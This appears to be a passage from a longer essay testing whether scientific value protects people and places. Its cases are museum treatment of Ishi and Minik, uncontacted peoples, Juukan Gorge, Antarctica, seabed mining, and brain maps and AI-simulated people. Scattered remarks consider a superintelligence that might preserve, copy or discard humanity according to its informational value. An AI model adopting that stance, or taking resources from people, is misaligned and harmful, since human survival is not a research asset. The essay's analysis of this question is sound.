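In 1911 a man whom anthropologists called Ishi came out of hiding in northern California. Settlers had killed most of his people, the Yahi, decades earlier, and he was the last known survivor. Scientists eager to study him took him to the University of California's anthropology museum in San Francisco, where he lived for almost five years and taught staff and visitors about his culture. The California Indian Museum and Cultural Center's *Ishi* (2012) reports that he caught tuberculosis in the city and, before he died in 1916, asked that nobody use his body for science.

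The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber, who had become Ishi's friend, tried to prevent an autopsy. If anyone mentioned the interests of science, he wrote, "science can go to hell". He added that the body had no scientific value and that people's interest in it would be mainly morbid. According to The New York Review of Books, Ishi's doctor, Saxton Pope, performed an autopsy anyway and left the brain for Kroeber to find. Kroeber then offered it to the Smithsonian, which took it in 1917 and kept it in a jar for 83 years.

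Keeping Ishi's brain that long didn't require a strong scientific reason, because it was easy to store. Kroeber had thought the body worthless to science. Ishi's language and memories were far more informative, and most of what he knew was lost when he died.

Native Californians campaigned in the 1990s for the return of Ishi's brain. A 1989 federal law required the Smithsonian to return such remains. The Smithsonian first told a delegation of Maidu, a neighbouring people, that they had no cultural connection to Ishi, and began its own search for his closest relatives. In May 1999, as Synapse's *Ishi* (2014) recounts, it chose the Redding Rancheria and the Pit River Tribe, whose members included descendants of the Yana, the larger people to which the Yahi belonged. The director of its natural history museum acknowledged that Ishi had not been the last of his kind, according to an encyclopedia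 article reproduced by CHISE. A California court released Ishi's ashes from a cemetery near San Francisco, and the two tribes buried them with the brain in August 2000.

Researchers gave Ishi a home, and some of them became his friends. But the Yahi had needed protection half a century earlier, when there were still enough of them to survive as a people.

### Minik

The explorer Robert Peary sailed into New York in September 1897 with six Inuit from north-west Greenland. According to Grave Reviews' *Minik* (2020), the anthropologist Franz Boas had asked him to bring one person for the American Museum of Natural History to study for a year. Peary had promised the three men, one woman and two children warm homes in a sunny land. The museum housed them in an overheated basement, and four soon died of illnesses to which they had no immunity, as PBS recounts. One survivor went home the next summer.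 The other, a boy named Minik, stayed in New York with a museum official's family.

Herr (2001) remarks in *Give Me My Father's Body* that the museum moved the dead from its temporary exhibits to its permanent collections. Among them was Qisuk, the father of a boy named Minik. Officials staged a funeral for Qisuk to deceive Minik, while the museum had the flesh removed from Qisuk's bones. Democracy Now!'s *The Story of Minik the Inuit* reports that Minik found out years later and begged for the skeleton, but the museum refused. He returned to Greenland in 1909. Harper writes in *Taissumani, August 3* that the bones of the four dead stayed in a box on a museum shelf until 1993, when they were finally buried in Greenland.

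The museum had wanted living people to study, but most of them died because of bad housing and infection, and it then preserved their skeletons for 95 years. Boas reportedly wanted one person for one year, so even the original request would have protected Inuit visitors only during the research.

### What a record can bring back

When Minik returned to Greenland, he could no longer speak his own language and had never learned to hunt. His relatives taught him both, and Nunatsiaq News' *Taissumani, July 20* says he learned quickly and well. He could learn them because a community in Greenland still spoke the language and hunted for a living.

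Old records can be extremely valuable when nobody still speaks a language. The Miami people of Oklahoma and Indiana have relearned theirs largely from documents, after the last fluent speakers died. In March 1890 Jesse Walter Fewkes, who later directed the Bureau, recorded the Passamaquoddy of Maine on wax cylinders because he believed they were dying out. Hochman (2014), in *Where do cultures go when they die*, notes that the Passamaquoddy still live there and have helped to preserve the recordings. People like Fewkes did something useful, and critics of later anthropologists would have less material to work with without this early fieldwork.

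Fewkes was wrong about the Passamaquoddy, though. If a people is certain to disappear, leaving its land alone has no option value, and the only sensible thing to do is record what one can. Officials who accepted such a prediction had one less reason to avoid making it come true. Powell's warning about disappearing customs is especially hard to regard as a neutral forecast, because he was recommending a policy that would make them disappear.

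A record also leaves out whatever happens after it is made. The peyote religion spread through the United States largely because removal had brought so many peoples together, so even a perfect description of their ceremonies in 1850 would not have included it. Musk expects an AI to want to see where humanity goes next, and an AI that kept only a record would miss developments like this one. The U.S. government tried to stamp out this new religion even though ethnologists on its own payroll wanted to study it.

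The Miami could use old documents to revive their language because some Miami people still wanted to speak it. Without them, linguists might have reconstructed the grammar, but nobody would have taught the language to their children. A record preserves some of what others might want to know about a people, but only a people who survive can go on to do things for their own reasons, including refusing to answer questions. Contemporary Zuni reportedly remain wary of anthropologists.

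### Peoples who refuse contact

Some peoples today refuse nearly all contact with outsiders. *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025), by the campaigning organization Survival International, counts at least 196 such peoples and groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil. Some are whole peoples, like the Sentinelese of India's Andaman Islands, while others are parts of larger peoples whose other members live among outsiders. They know that outsiders exist, and many avoid contact because of past massacres and epidemics. Survival had estimated at least 70 in 2000. The number has risen because monitoring has improved and because loggers and miners have pushed more groups into view.

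Survival finds that logging threatens nearly 65 per cent of the groups, mining more than 40 per cent, and farming businesses more than 20 per cent. Drug traffickers threaten over 30 per cent and missionaries about one in six. It warns that almost half of the groups could be wiped out within ten years if these activities continue. That forecast comes from an advocacy group and is hard to check, but disease alone makes it plausible. Survival says infections typically kill more than 80 per cent of a newly contacted people in the Brazilian Amazon.

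Until the mid-1980s most South American governments thought contact was good for uncontacted peoples, and Brazil had spent decades seeking it. So many people died from contact that in 1987 Brazil became the first country to adopt a policy of no contact. When its Indigenous affairs agency, FUNAI, finds evidence of an uncontacted group, it can issue an order that closes the land while officials work towards full legal recognition. Nobody may enter except to protect or monitor the territory. Peru, Bolivia, Colombia and Ecuador have since adopted similar policies.

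Enforcement is often slow. FUNAI confirmed in 1999 that a group of Kawahiva were living in Mato Grosso, where loggers and ranchers wanted the forest. In 2005 a judge overturned the order protecting their land. The order was later reinstated, but Survival reported in 2025 that the government had still not fully recognized the territory. Peru's government can open reserves for uncontacted peoples to oil drilling or mining if it decides this is in the national interest.

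India has no national policy on uncontacted peoples, but a 1956 regulation bars outsiders from the lands of several peoples in the Andaman and Nicobar Islands without official permission. From the 1960s to the late 1990s, officials themselves repeatedly visited the Sentinelese, sometimes with anthropologists, and left coconuts and other gifts. In 1974 a party with a film crew left a doll and a live pig on the beach. The Sentinelese speared both and shot one of the filmmakers in the thigh with an arrow. After protests, the government ended these visits and adopted a policy of "eyes on, hands off", under which it watches the island from a distance.

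The same regulation covers the Shompen, who live on Great Nicobar and also mostly avoid outsiders. The government plans to build a huge port, a city and a military base on the island, although it warned against a major port in its 2015 policy on the Shompen. Survival describes no comparable plan for the Sentinelese's island. The two peoples have the same legal protection and are presumably of about equal interest to anthropologists, but they face very different prospects. The most obvious difference between their situations is what the government wants to do with their land.

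Distance helps these peoples mainly by making their land harder to exploit, and that protection weakens when someone builds a road. Law can help even where the land is valuable, as Brazil's orders sometimes do, but only if a government enforces it. The usual reasons for the no-contact policies are that contact spreads disease and that peoples have a right to decide whom they meet. International law requires a people's free and informed consent before outsiders use its land, and nobody can obtain consent from people who refuse to talk. Survival lists anthropologists among the people who campaign for these groups, but they campaign for the same reasons as everyone else, and none of the policies is based on the groups' value to research.

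Research interest would be a reason to break the no-contact policies. Outsiders know very little about how the Sentinelese live or what language they speak, and the obvious way to find out is to land on the island, which could start an epidemic. An AI with good enough sensors might learn a great deal without going near them. It would then have less reason to intrude, though it might still have another use for the forest.

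Brazil has protected people about whom it knew almost nothing. In 1998 it fully recognized the Massaco territory for an uncontacted people whom no outsider had yet seen, and its no-contact policy barred officials from going in to meet them.

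## Mining where the ground has scientific value

Governments that protect uncontacted peoples act mainly for the people's sake, so we can learn little from these cases about what scientific interest could achieve alone. Mining disputes are better evidence, because a mine usually destroys the ground that scientists want to study, and somebody has often estimated the value of the ore. In Western Australia, a company blew up a rock shelter that its own archaeologists had ranked among the most important in the country. Governments have banned mining in Antarctica, where nobody has yet found a way to make it profitable. They are still arguing about the rules for mining the Pacific seabed.

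### Consent first, excavation second

Juukan Gorge is in the Pilbara, an iron-rich region of Western Australia, on the land of the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura (PKKP) peoples. Two of its rock shelters, Juukan 1 and Juukan 2, stood beside Rio Tinto's Brockman 4 iron ore mine. *Results from Juukan Gorge show 47,000 years of Aboriginal heritage was destroyed* (Slack, Ralph and Law, 2024) reports that people first used Juukan 2 around 47,000 years ago. They probably used it throughout the last ice age, and were still using it a few decades before the blast that destroyed it.

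*A Way Forward* (2021), the report of a parliamentary inquiry by the Joint Standing Committee on Northern Australia, traces how Rio Tinto came to destroy the shelters at Juukan. Archaeologists made test digs in 2008 and dated Juukan 2 to at least 22,000 years ago and Juukan 1 to at least 32,000. In 2012 the company's engineers drew up four designs for the pit. Three avoided the shelters, by varying distances, but the company chose the one that did not.

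Rio Tinto's chief executive, Jean-Sébastien Jacques, told the inquiry that choosing the fourth design gave the company access to about eight million tons of high-value ore, according to Engineering News' *Rio Tinto's prize for blowing up ancient history*. The ore's net present value, meaning expected future profits discounted to the date of the decision, was around $135 million. The company's iron ore business made about $4.6 billion in the first half of 2020, so the ore under the shelters was worth less than a week's profit. Rio Tinto never told the PKKP about the other three designs.

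Rio Tinto needed a minister's consent to damage the shelters under section 18 of the state's Aboriginal Heritage Act 1972. The PKKP later found that, in its application, the company had entered "N/A" for the site's significance to living Aboriginal people and left out a recommendation from the archaeologist Michael Slack about preserving Juukan 2. The minister granted consent on 31 December 2013, on the sole condition that Rio Tinto report afterwards how much damage it had done.

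Archaeologists did most of the digging after that. Slack's team made three trips between May and August 2014, and the first produced a radiocarbon date of 43,000 years, nearly double the earlier minimum for Juukan 2. In August, Slack told Rio Tinto that the shelter was one of the most archaeologically significant sites in Australia. The Joint Standing Committee on Northern Australia's *Never Again* (2020) reports that the company's studies had uncovered about 7,000 artefacts, including a grinding stone dated to 30,000 years ago and fragments of a 4,000-year-old belt made of human hair that geneticists have linked to the PKKP.

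The 2014 results arrived five months too late to affect the minister's decision, and the committee found that the law offered no way to reverse a consent when new evidence emerged. Rio Tinto could still have redrawn the pit voluntarily in the almost six years before the blast, but it did not.

### The blast

In September 2014 Rio Tinto's heritage staff asked colleagues to change the status of the two shelters in the company's mapping database. The change removed the buffer zone around the shelters from the mine planners' maps, so the planners got no warning when they later approached the site. In 2016 the company displayed a latex peel of one of the excavated walls in the mine's administration building. In December 2018 Slack wrote in the final report that Juukan 2 was of "the highest archaeological significance in Australia".

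On 15 May 2020 the PKKP learned that Rio Tinto planned to blast beside the shelters two days later, and they asked it to stop. They also considered applying for federal emergency protection, but under their agreement with the company they first had to give it 30 business days' notice and get its permission. Rio Tinto maintains that the PKKP had known for years that it would disturb the shelters. The PKKP say they thought the state's consent to disturb the shelters was a precaution against accidental damage, and that a mine manager told their heritage adviser in October 2019 that the shelters were not in danger.

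Rio Tinto postponed the blast several times, but its crews kept loading explosives, partly because the technical staff wrongly assumed that loading had already finished. The company then discovered that the blast would also damage three other heritage sites, for which it had no consent. According to the PKKP, Rio Tinto removed seven charges to protect those three sites and did not try to remove the charges nearest the shelters. Rio Tinto replied that the charges in the first 226 holes, loaded on 13 May, had done most of the damage. It fired the blast on 24 May.

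The archaeologist who excavated Juukan 2 gave it the highest possible rating for scientific importance, but when Rio Tinto removed explosives, it did so to protect three other sites that it had no permission to damage. The case offers an unusually clear comparison between scientific importance and a legal prohibition, and only the prohibition made the company act.

### Did salvage make destruction easier to justify?

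In *salvage excavation*, archaeologists remove what they can from a site before builders or miners destroy it. It resembles the salvage ethnography of Powell's time, except that archaeologists collect objects and soil samples instead of recording customs.

The 2014 dig cannot have caused the decision to mine, because Rio Tinto had already chosen the mine's design and obtained consent. But a dig had been part of the plan from the start. A 2008 survey report stated that the company would seek permission to excavate the sites fully and salvage the artefacts, and would ultimately get consent to remove the sites to make way for the mine. Accepting that plan meant accepting that a collection of artefacts could replace the sites themselves.

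The finished dig also affected how the company behaved. Rio Tinto told the inquiry that it had gone ahead because it had legal approval and "the salvage was complete". Its board reviewed the case in August 2020 and concluded that staff no longer thought the site needed active management once archaeologists had confirmed that all the artefacts were out. So salvage made the destruction easier by leading staff to treat an important place as a finished task. But the excavation also gave the PKKP and the public their best evidence of what was at stake. If the mine was certain to go ahead, digging first was clearly better than not digging.

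However, archaeologists may not have removed everything. Cedar News' *The extraordinary discoveries emerging from the ruins of Juukan Gorge* (2026) reports that they have since found a huge trove of artefacts in the soil there. Even in a thorough salvage dig, archaeologists cannot save most of the site for later study the way NASA saves most of its asteroid dust, because whatever they leave will soon be gone. They have to use the methods of the day on everything they hope to learn from.

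Salvaged material can also be lost later. In the early 1990s archaeologists salvaged material from at least 28 sites at Marandoo, another Pilbara mine, on the land of the Eastern Guruma people. The finds went to a university in Darwin, which stored some of them in a rusted sea container. In 1996 the university admitted that material from an 18,000-year-old rock shelter had gone to the city tip by accident. The Eastern Guruma believe that the dumping affected at least 20 of the 28 sites. For some of these, the finds were the only remaining proof that the site had existed, because the mine had destroyed the site and nobody had produced reports or photographs. The Eastern Guruma did not learn of the dumping until 2021.

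The PKKP objected mainly to a loss that boxes of excavated artefacts could not make up for. Burchell Hayes, a grandson of the man the gorge is named after, described each shelter as a museum of heritage, but he also told the committee that the spirits of his relatives, including people who had died recently, had come to rest in the gorge. The PKKP also could not get to the boxes, which were in temporary storage until after the blast.

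### What changed afterwards

The blast destroyed Juukan 2, the gorge's most important shelter, while Juukan 1 appears to be largely intact. Three senior executives, including Jacques, lost their jobs. Rio Tinto agreed to a moratorium on mining in the area and moved the artefacts to a purpose-built facility. Public anger and pressure from investors have made the gorge much safer than it was before the blast.

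The law has changed less than the outcry suggested it would. Western Australia passed a new heritage act in 2021, which took effect in July 2023, but repealed it within months after farmers and other landowners complained about the burden. The state went back to the 1972 act with some amendments. Under one of them, a company must tell the minister if it learns something new and important about a site, and the minister can then reconsider the consent. That rule could have led the minister to reconsider the consent for Juukan Gorge after Slack's findings in 2014.

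Juukan Gorge was unusual mainly in how much archaeologists knew about it. According to a review the committee cites, miners have destroyed at least 434 heritage sites on Eastern Guruma land alone. When Aboriginal landholders do not agree to a mine or other project, a national tribunal can decide whether it goes ahead. The Kimberley Land Council calculated that the tribunal had said no in only three of 163 rulings since 1994.

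### Antarctica

Antarctica is the best example in this report of a place that people have kept intact and used for science. In 1959 the twelve countries that had been doing research there signed the Antarctic Treaty, which reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and guarantees freedom of scientific investigation. The treaty does not mention mining, but the Madrid Protocol, signed in 1991 and in force since 1998, does. It designates Antarctica as "a natural reserve, devoted to peace and science", and its Article 7 bans all activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research.

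The protocol also gives science as a reason for protection. It requires governments to consider Antarctica's value for research, along with its wilderness and beauty, when planning any activity there, and to give research priority. That research has been very valuable. British scientists discovered the ozone hole from Antarctic measurements in 1985, and European drillers have recovered ice that records 800,000 years of the Earth's climate. Governments have preserved the whole Antarctic environment for more than sixty years, rather than only storing samples of its ice.

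At least three other things could explain this, though. One is a dispute over territory. Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlap. The United States and Russia recognize none of the claims but reserve the right to make their own. Article IV of the treaty freezes the dispute, so nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim. A mining company would need a licence, and a licence from any one government would reopen the argument about who owns the land.

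Science was very useful to governments in this situation, because they could build stations and fly flags without conceding anything about who owned the land. Under the Antarctic Treaty, a country that joins later gets a vote only while it shows its interest by doing substantial research, for example by setting up a station. Some of the science in Antarctica is therefore done because governments want a vote, and they might want one partly in case mining ever becomes possible.

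But the frozen claims don't explain the ban, because governments had already agreed on rules for mining that left the question of ownership open. The convention they adopted in 1988, after six years of negotiation, would have allowed mining under strict conditions and required a consensus before any area could be opened. Governments would hardly have spent six years on these rules if they had thought that the claims or the value of research ruled out mining.

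Another explanation for the mining ban is cost. Ice covers about 98 per cent of Antarctica and is around two kilometres thick on average. Ships can reach most of the coast for only part of the year, and icebergs would threaten any offshore rig. Geologists know of coal and iron ore there, but companies can get both far more easily elsewhere. Governments therefore gave up almost no profit available at the time when they banned mining. Cost explains why they accepted the ban easily, but not why they wanted one, since companies had little reason to mine at a loss anyway.

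Environmental campaigning best explains the timing. Greenpeace set up its own Antarctic base in 1987 and called for a "world park", and the French oceanographer Jacques Cousteau gathered a huge petition against the mining convention. In early 1989 an Argentine supply ship ran aground and leaked fuel near the Antarctic Peninsula, and two months later the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska. That May, Australia announced that it would not sign the convention, and France soon took the same position. Their refusals blocked the convention, which could not take effect without every country that had a territorial claim in Antarctica. Australia also had a financial motive, since it claims 42 per cent of the continent and some of its ministers disliked a scheme that promised it no royalties.

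Campaigners valued Antarctic science, but they also complained about the scientists, who dumped rubbish at their stations and, in the French case, blasted islands where penguins nested in order to build an airstrip. The protocol restricts research as well as mining. It requires scientists to assess the environmental effects of their projects in advance, and it made them remove their sled dogs by 1994. An agreement designed only to produce as much knowledge as possible would probably have been less strict.

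The sea around Antarctica is a useful test, because its resources were valuable and within reach. Whalers killed around two million whales in the Southern Hemisphere during the twentieth century, even though biologists knew very little about these animals. Fishing fleets still catch krill near the Peninsula, under an international limit. For decades after most countries stopped commercial whaling, Japan killed whales in Antarctic waters under an exemption for research and sold the meat. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that the programme Japan was then running did not qualify as scientific research.

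The mining ban has a similar exemption, which is hard to police because a seismic survey for geologists looks much like a survey for an oil company. In 2024 the geographer Klaus Dodds told a British parliamentary committee that Russian surveys in the Weddell Sea might amount to prospecting. Russia says the surveys are scientific.

### What can change from 2048

The mining ban has no expiry date. Until January 2048, the countries with votes under the treaty can change it only by unanimous agreement. After that, any one of them can call a conference to review the protocol. A change would need the support of a majority of the parties, including at least 20 of the 26 countries that had votes when governments adopted the protocol. Three-quarters of the countries with votes, including all of the original 26, would then have to ratify it before it took effect. Governments could lift the ban only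 if binding rules for mining were also in force.

A government has one way to leave the protocol. If a conference adopts a change and it still hasn't taken effect three years later, any party can give notice of withdrawal, which takes effect two years after that. No country could leave this way before 2053, and at least 20 of the original 26 would first have to vote for a change.

These rules give governments many chances to block mining and make it hard for any one government to start. But the rules work only if countries keep obeying them. Countries have not yet been seriously tempted to break them, but might be if warming exposes more rock or metals become scarce enough.

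### The Pacific seabed

The Clarion-Clipperton Zone is an area of deep seabed between Hawaii and Mexico, mostly 4,000 to 5,500 metres down. Lumps of metal called *polymetallic nodules*, many about the size of a potato, lie on the mud. They contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese, which manufacturers use in batteries and steel. In 2025 The Metals Company (TMC), a Canadian firm, estimated that its first mining block alone had a net present value of $5.5 billion. TMC benefits from a high estimate, and changes in metal prices could easily alter the figure.

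Biologists know very little about what lives in the zone. In 2023 Muriel Rabone and colleagues counted 5,578 animal species in records from it, of which only 436 had scientific names. Many of the animals live attached to the nodules, which grow by a few millimetres in a million years, so mining them also removes a habitat that won't come back on any human timescale. Engineers tested a mining machine there in 1979. When researchers visited the site 44 years later, the machine's tracks were still visible, although some animals had moved back in.

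Most of the seabed outside national waters comes under the International Seabed Authority, which governments set up under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The Authority has given contractors more than a dozen licences to explore the zone, and requires them to carry out a *baseline survey* of the animals, water and sediment before mining. Much of what biologists know about the zone comes from voyages that contractors paid for. Rio Tinto also paid for the digs at Juukan Gorge. In both places, people learned how much there was to study largely because a company wanted to mine there.

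A baseline lets scientists measure how much a mine has changed the seabed, but it is less useful for preventing the mine. The Authority's governing council must refuse to open an area if there is substantial evidence of a risk of serious harm, but missing knowledge is not evidence of harm. Nobody can show that a mine would wipe out a species that has not been described. Under that standard, thousands of unnamed species count as missing information, although for a biologist they are the strongest reason to leave the area alone.

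About forty governments have called for a ban, moratorium or pause on deep-sea mining until scientists know more. This argument from option value is a good one here, because the nodules will still be there in fifty years and a patient owner loses only time by waiting. It is less persuasive to a company with investors to repay, or to a government that wants its own supply of metals before a rival gets one.

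The Authority's rules keep some seabed untouched. Before testing or mining, each contractor has to mark out an *impact reference zone*, where scientists will track the damage, and a *preservation reference zone*, where nobody may mine, for comparison. Scott Alexander's joke about a curious AI that keeps half of humanity as a control group describes much the same arrangement. A control area preserves a living system, but it only has to be large and similar enough for the comparison, and its purpose depends on mining nearby.

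The Authority has also closed 13 much larger areas to mining, which cover nearly 2 million square kilometres. The standard design is a square core 200 kilometres across with a 100-kilometre buffer on every side. These areas are meant to protect species as well as to help research. But the Authority placed the first nine, chosen in 2012, mainly around the edges of the zone because contractors already held much of the middle. Biologists have sampled few of the protected areas properly, so nobody is sure how many of the species in the mining areas also live there.

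In 2021 Nauru, an island state that sponsors a TMC subsidiary, used a clause that gave the Authority two years to finish its *mining code*, the rules it needs before commercial mining can begin. The deadline passed in July 2023, and the Authority still had no code when its July 2025 session ended.

The United States never joined the convention and has its own law on seabed mining, passed in 1980. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under that law, and within days TMC's American subsidiary applied to mine in the zone without the Authority's approval. The Authority's secretary-general objected that no country may authorize mining there on its own. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which handles the permits, began allowing companies to apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together, and TMC filed a combined application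 for a larger area.

The American law also provides for "stable reference areas" where nobody may mine, so that scientists can assess the effects of mining elsewhere, but it does not require the government to withdraw any substantial area from mining for this purpose.

### Value, law and outcome

| | Juukan Gorge | Antarctica | Clarion-Clipperton Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource value | About $135 million | Almost none at present costs | $5.5 billion for one block, by the company's estimate |
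| Who could allow mining | One state minister | From 2048, all 26 original voting countries, among others | The Seabed Authority, or one US agency acting alone |
| Role of science | Salvage before the blast | A stated purpose of the protection | Baseline surveys and comparison areas |
| Outcome | Juukan 2 destroyed in 2020 | No mining | Test mining, with no commercial mining by January 2026 |

Scientific importance does not explain why these outcomes differ, since researchers had excellent reasons to want all three places left alone. Antarctica has both the strongest legal protection and the lowest resource value, so it is hard to say which has kept miners out. The two are probably connected, because governments find it easiest to give up resources that nobody can yet sell.

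The seabed may help to distinguish between these explanations. For decades, like Antarctica, it was valuable for research, hostile to work in and unprofitable to mine. Governments could have banned mining when a ban would have cost them little. Instead, they set up an authority to organize mining, and set aside protected areas after contractors had taken much of the best ground. Now that mining might be profitable, a government that wants to stop it has to persuade others to give up income they expect.

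Juukan Gorge also suggests that protection can fail even when a company can easily afford it. Rio Tinto had three designs that would have preserved both shelters, and preserving them would have cost $135 million, less than a week's profit. An optimizer, however rich, would have chosen one of those designs only if it valued the shelters' information at more than that.

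## Brain maps, simulated people and other substitutes

At Juukan Gorge, archaeologists could save only what they could dig up and carry away. A superintelligence might make much better copies of the things it destroyed, and the more it could learn from those copies, the weaker Musk's argument is. A drug company can already use a gene sequence instead of a forest for many purposes, but a substitute for humanity would have to reproduce how people think and behave. Some scientists are working on this by mapping brains cell by cell, and others by training computer models on records of what people say and choose.

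### Cutting up a brain to map it

A *connectome* is a map of the neurons (nerve cells) in a brain and the *synapses*, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Researchers usually trace synapses with electron microscopes, which requires cutting the brain into extremely thin slices, so mapping is a form of destructive sampling.

In 2013 a team led by the neuroscientist Davi Bock put the poppy-seed-sized brain of an adult female fruit fly into a hardening solution. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Unveil the First-Ever Complete Map of an Adult Fruit Fly's Brain* reports that by 2018 the team had cut the brain into 7,050 slices and taken 21 million pictures. Software then lined up the pictures and traced each neuron from slice to slice, but it made so many mistakes that people had to correct its work. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues,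 2024) estimates that the corrections took 33 person-years. The finished map shows 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them.

The brain contains around 130 million synapses, so more than half are missing from the map. Many of the missing synapses are on fine twigs that nobody could attach to the right neuron. The map includes nearly all the strong connections but misses some weak ones. Better software may recover more synapses from the same pictures, but it can't recover what the pictures don't show.

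In 1979 the biologist Francis Crick gave "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue", together with the activity of all its neurons, as an example of the impossible. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes a project called MICrONS that came close to producing it. The team recorded about 76,000 neurons in a living mouse while it watched film clips on a treadmill, then removed the tissue and cut it into 27,972 slices. Staff watched the cutting machine in shifts for 12 days, ready to stop it if they risked losing several slices in a row. Five microscopes took six months to photograph the slices, which contained more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. The team had to record the neurons' activity before slicing the brain because they could not do it afterwards.

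Brain maps are getting larger. Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* describes a map of a fly's brain and nerve cord that appeared in June 2026. In September, Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, announced the publication of another map, of a male fly, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Their team has also released preliminary data on the wiring and activity of a single zebrafish larva's brain. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many as the male fly, and Januszewski and Jain say that modelling one remains out of reach. A superintelligence might not face the same limit as today's laboratories.

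### What a wiring diagram can predict

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a working simulation built from the female fly's connectome. Each simulated neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires when the total passes a threshold. The researchers took almost everything else from the connectome and earlier measurements, and had only one number to adjust, the strength of a single synapse.

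They then activated 106 types of neuron, first in the simulation and then in living flies, to see which ones made a fly extend its feeding tube. The simulation picked out 11 types, and 10 of them worked in real flies. Four of the other 95 types also worked, so the simulation was right about 101 of the 106, or 95 per cent. That slightly overstates how well it did, because only 14 types had any effect and guessing "no" every time would have scored 87 per cent. Finding 10 of the 14 is still impressive for a model built mostly from a dead fly's anatomy. The exact wiring mattered too. Simulated sugar activated a feeding neuron in every run with the real connection strengths, but in only one of 100 runs after the team shuffled them.

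One of the simulation's failures involved a type of neuron that seems to rely on *neuropeptides*, signalling chemicals that can drift to other neurons without crossing a synapse. A wiring diagram does not show these signals, how easily each neuron fires, or how its connections change as the animal learns.

These omissions matter a lot even in a tiny animal. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published their wiring in 1986. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, stimulated neurons one at a time in 113 living worms and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. A simulation based on the wiring predicted the strength of each pair's response less accurately than the average response across all pairs did. Predictions were somewhat better for mutant worms that could not release many of the chemicals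 that drift between neurons, which suggests that the simulation failed partly because the map left those chemicals out.

Researchers can also ignore the wiring and train a model on recordings of a living brain. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching videos, then adapted it to new mice. For the MICrONS mouse, they had about 42 minutes of suitable recordings from each session. The typical correlation between predicted and actual responses to new videos was between 0.58 and 0.76, where 1 is the best any model could achieve with such noisy data. Wang and colleagues point out that researchers can keep running virtual experiments on such a model after they have destroyed the tissue. Alexander predicted that a curious AI would treat people in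 much the same way.

The model also needed less data from each new mouse because it had already learned from others. It could reach a correlation of 0.65 from less than 30 minutes of recordings, whereas a model trained on one mouse alone needed more than an hour. Mice are partly redundant as research subjects, like the plants that drug companies screen. But this model predicts only how part of the brain responds to what a mouse sees, so it can't predict what the mouse will do next week.

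*When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) gives more reason to be careful about models based on wiring. Liu simulated a part of the fly's brain that learns about smells, and compared the real wiring with a shuffled version. The real wiring did better when Liu tuned each version freely, but it did worse when he allowed only settings consistent with measurements from flies. At the most realistic setting, the model with the real wiring could not learn at all. Real flies do learn, so something was missing from the model. Other results were more robust; for example, the fly's internal compass needed its real layout under every method of comparison.

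A rough copy may still be enough for some questions. Therianos (2026), in *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, found that the overall response of a simulated fly larva's brain depended mostly on general statistics, such as how many connections each neuron had, but the exact wiring affected where a signal went. With the real wiring, a small input stayed within about a fifth of the network's core, while in networks with similar statistics it spread through two-thirds.

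In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and released a video of a simulated fly brain controlling a virtual body. Two weeks later the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team showed that a simulated worm brain could make a virtual fly walk too (The Transmitter, *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*). Both teams had used trial-and-error training to connect the brain to the body, which can produce realistic walking from a network that is nothing like a fly's. Philip Shiu, who led the work on the feeding simulation and is now Eon's head of engineering, conceded that the company's fly was not a full copy. A simulation can therefore look lifelike without containing much information about the animal.

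### Simulated survey respondents

Researchers may be able to predict what people will say without mapping their brains. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys, played games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. The researchers gave a language model the information about each person, except the answers it had to predict, and told it to respond as that person would. They also asked the participants the same questions again two weeks later, because people do not always answer a question the same way twice.

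The revised version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. These are its results on 150 questions from a standard American social survey:

| Method of predicting a person's answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation from age, sex, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
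| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best of these simulations matched participants' answers 92 per cent as well as the participants matched their own when asked again. That figure is flattering, because always choosing the most common answer would score 59.3 per cent. The simulation closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency, which is still a lot to learn about someone from one interview and some questionnaires. When the researchers deleted a random 80 per cent of each interview transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1 per cent, so a fifth of the interview provided about three-quarters of its benefit.

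The simulations were much worse at predicting what people did with money. In the games, they were no more accurate than assuming everyone made the average choice, and they acted too much like the self-interested players in economics textbooks. They also exaggerated the effects of the psychology experiments, typically about fivefold, although they were good at predicting which effects would be larger. Their answers varied less than real people's. An AI that studied only these simulations would think humans were more selfish, more alike and easier to influence than they are.

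In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues described Centaur, a broader model of human behaviour, in *Nature*. They built it by training a language model on records of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than specialized psychological models in nearly every experiment, and it still worked when the researchers changed the story or structure of a task.

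Critics doubt that this makes Centaur a model of the human mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur predicts behaviour without specifying any mechanism that produces it, and that the same method could fit data that did not come from humans. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that researchers who compare only outputs cannot tell a system that thinks like a person from one that does not.

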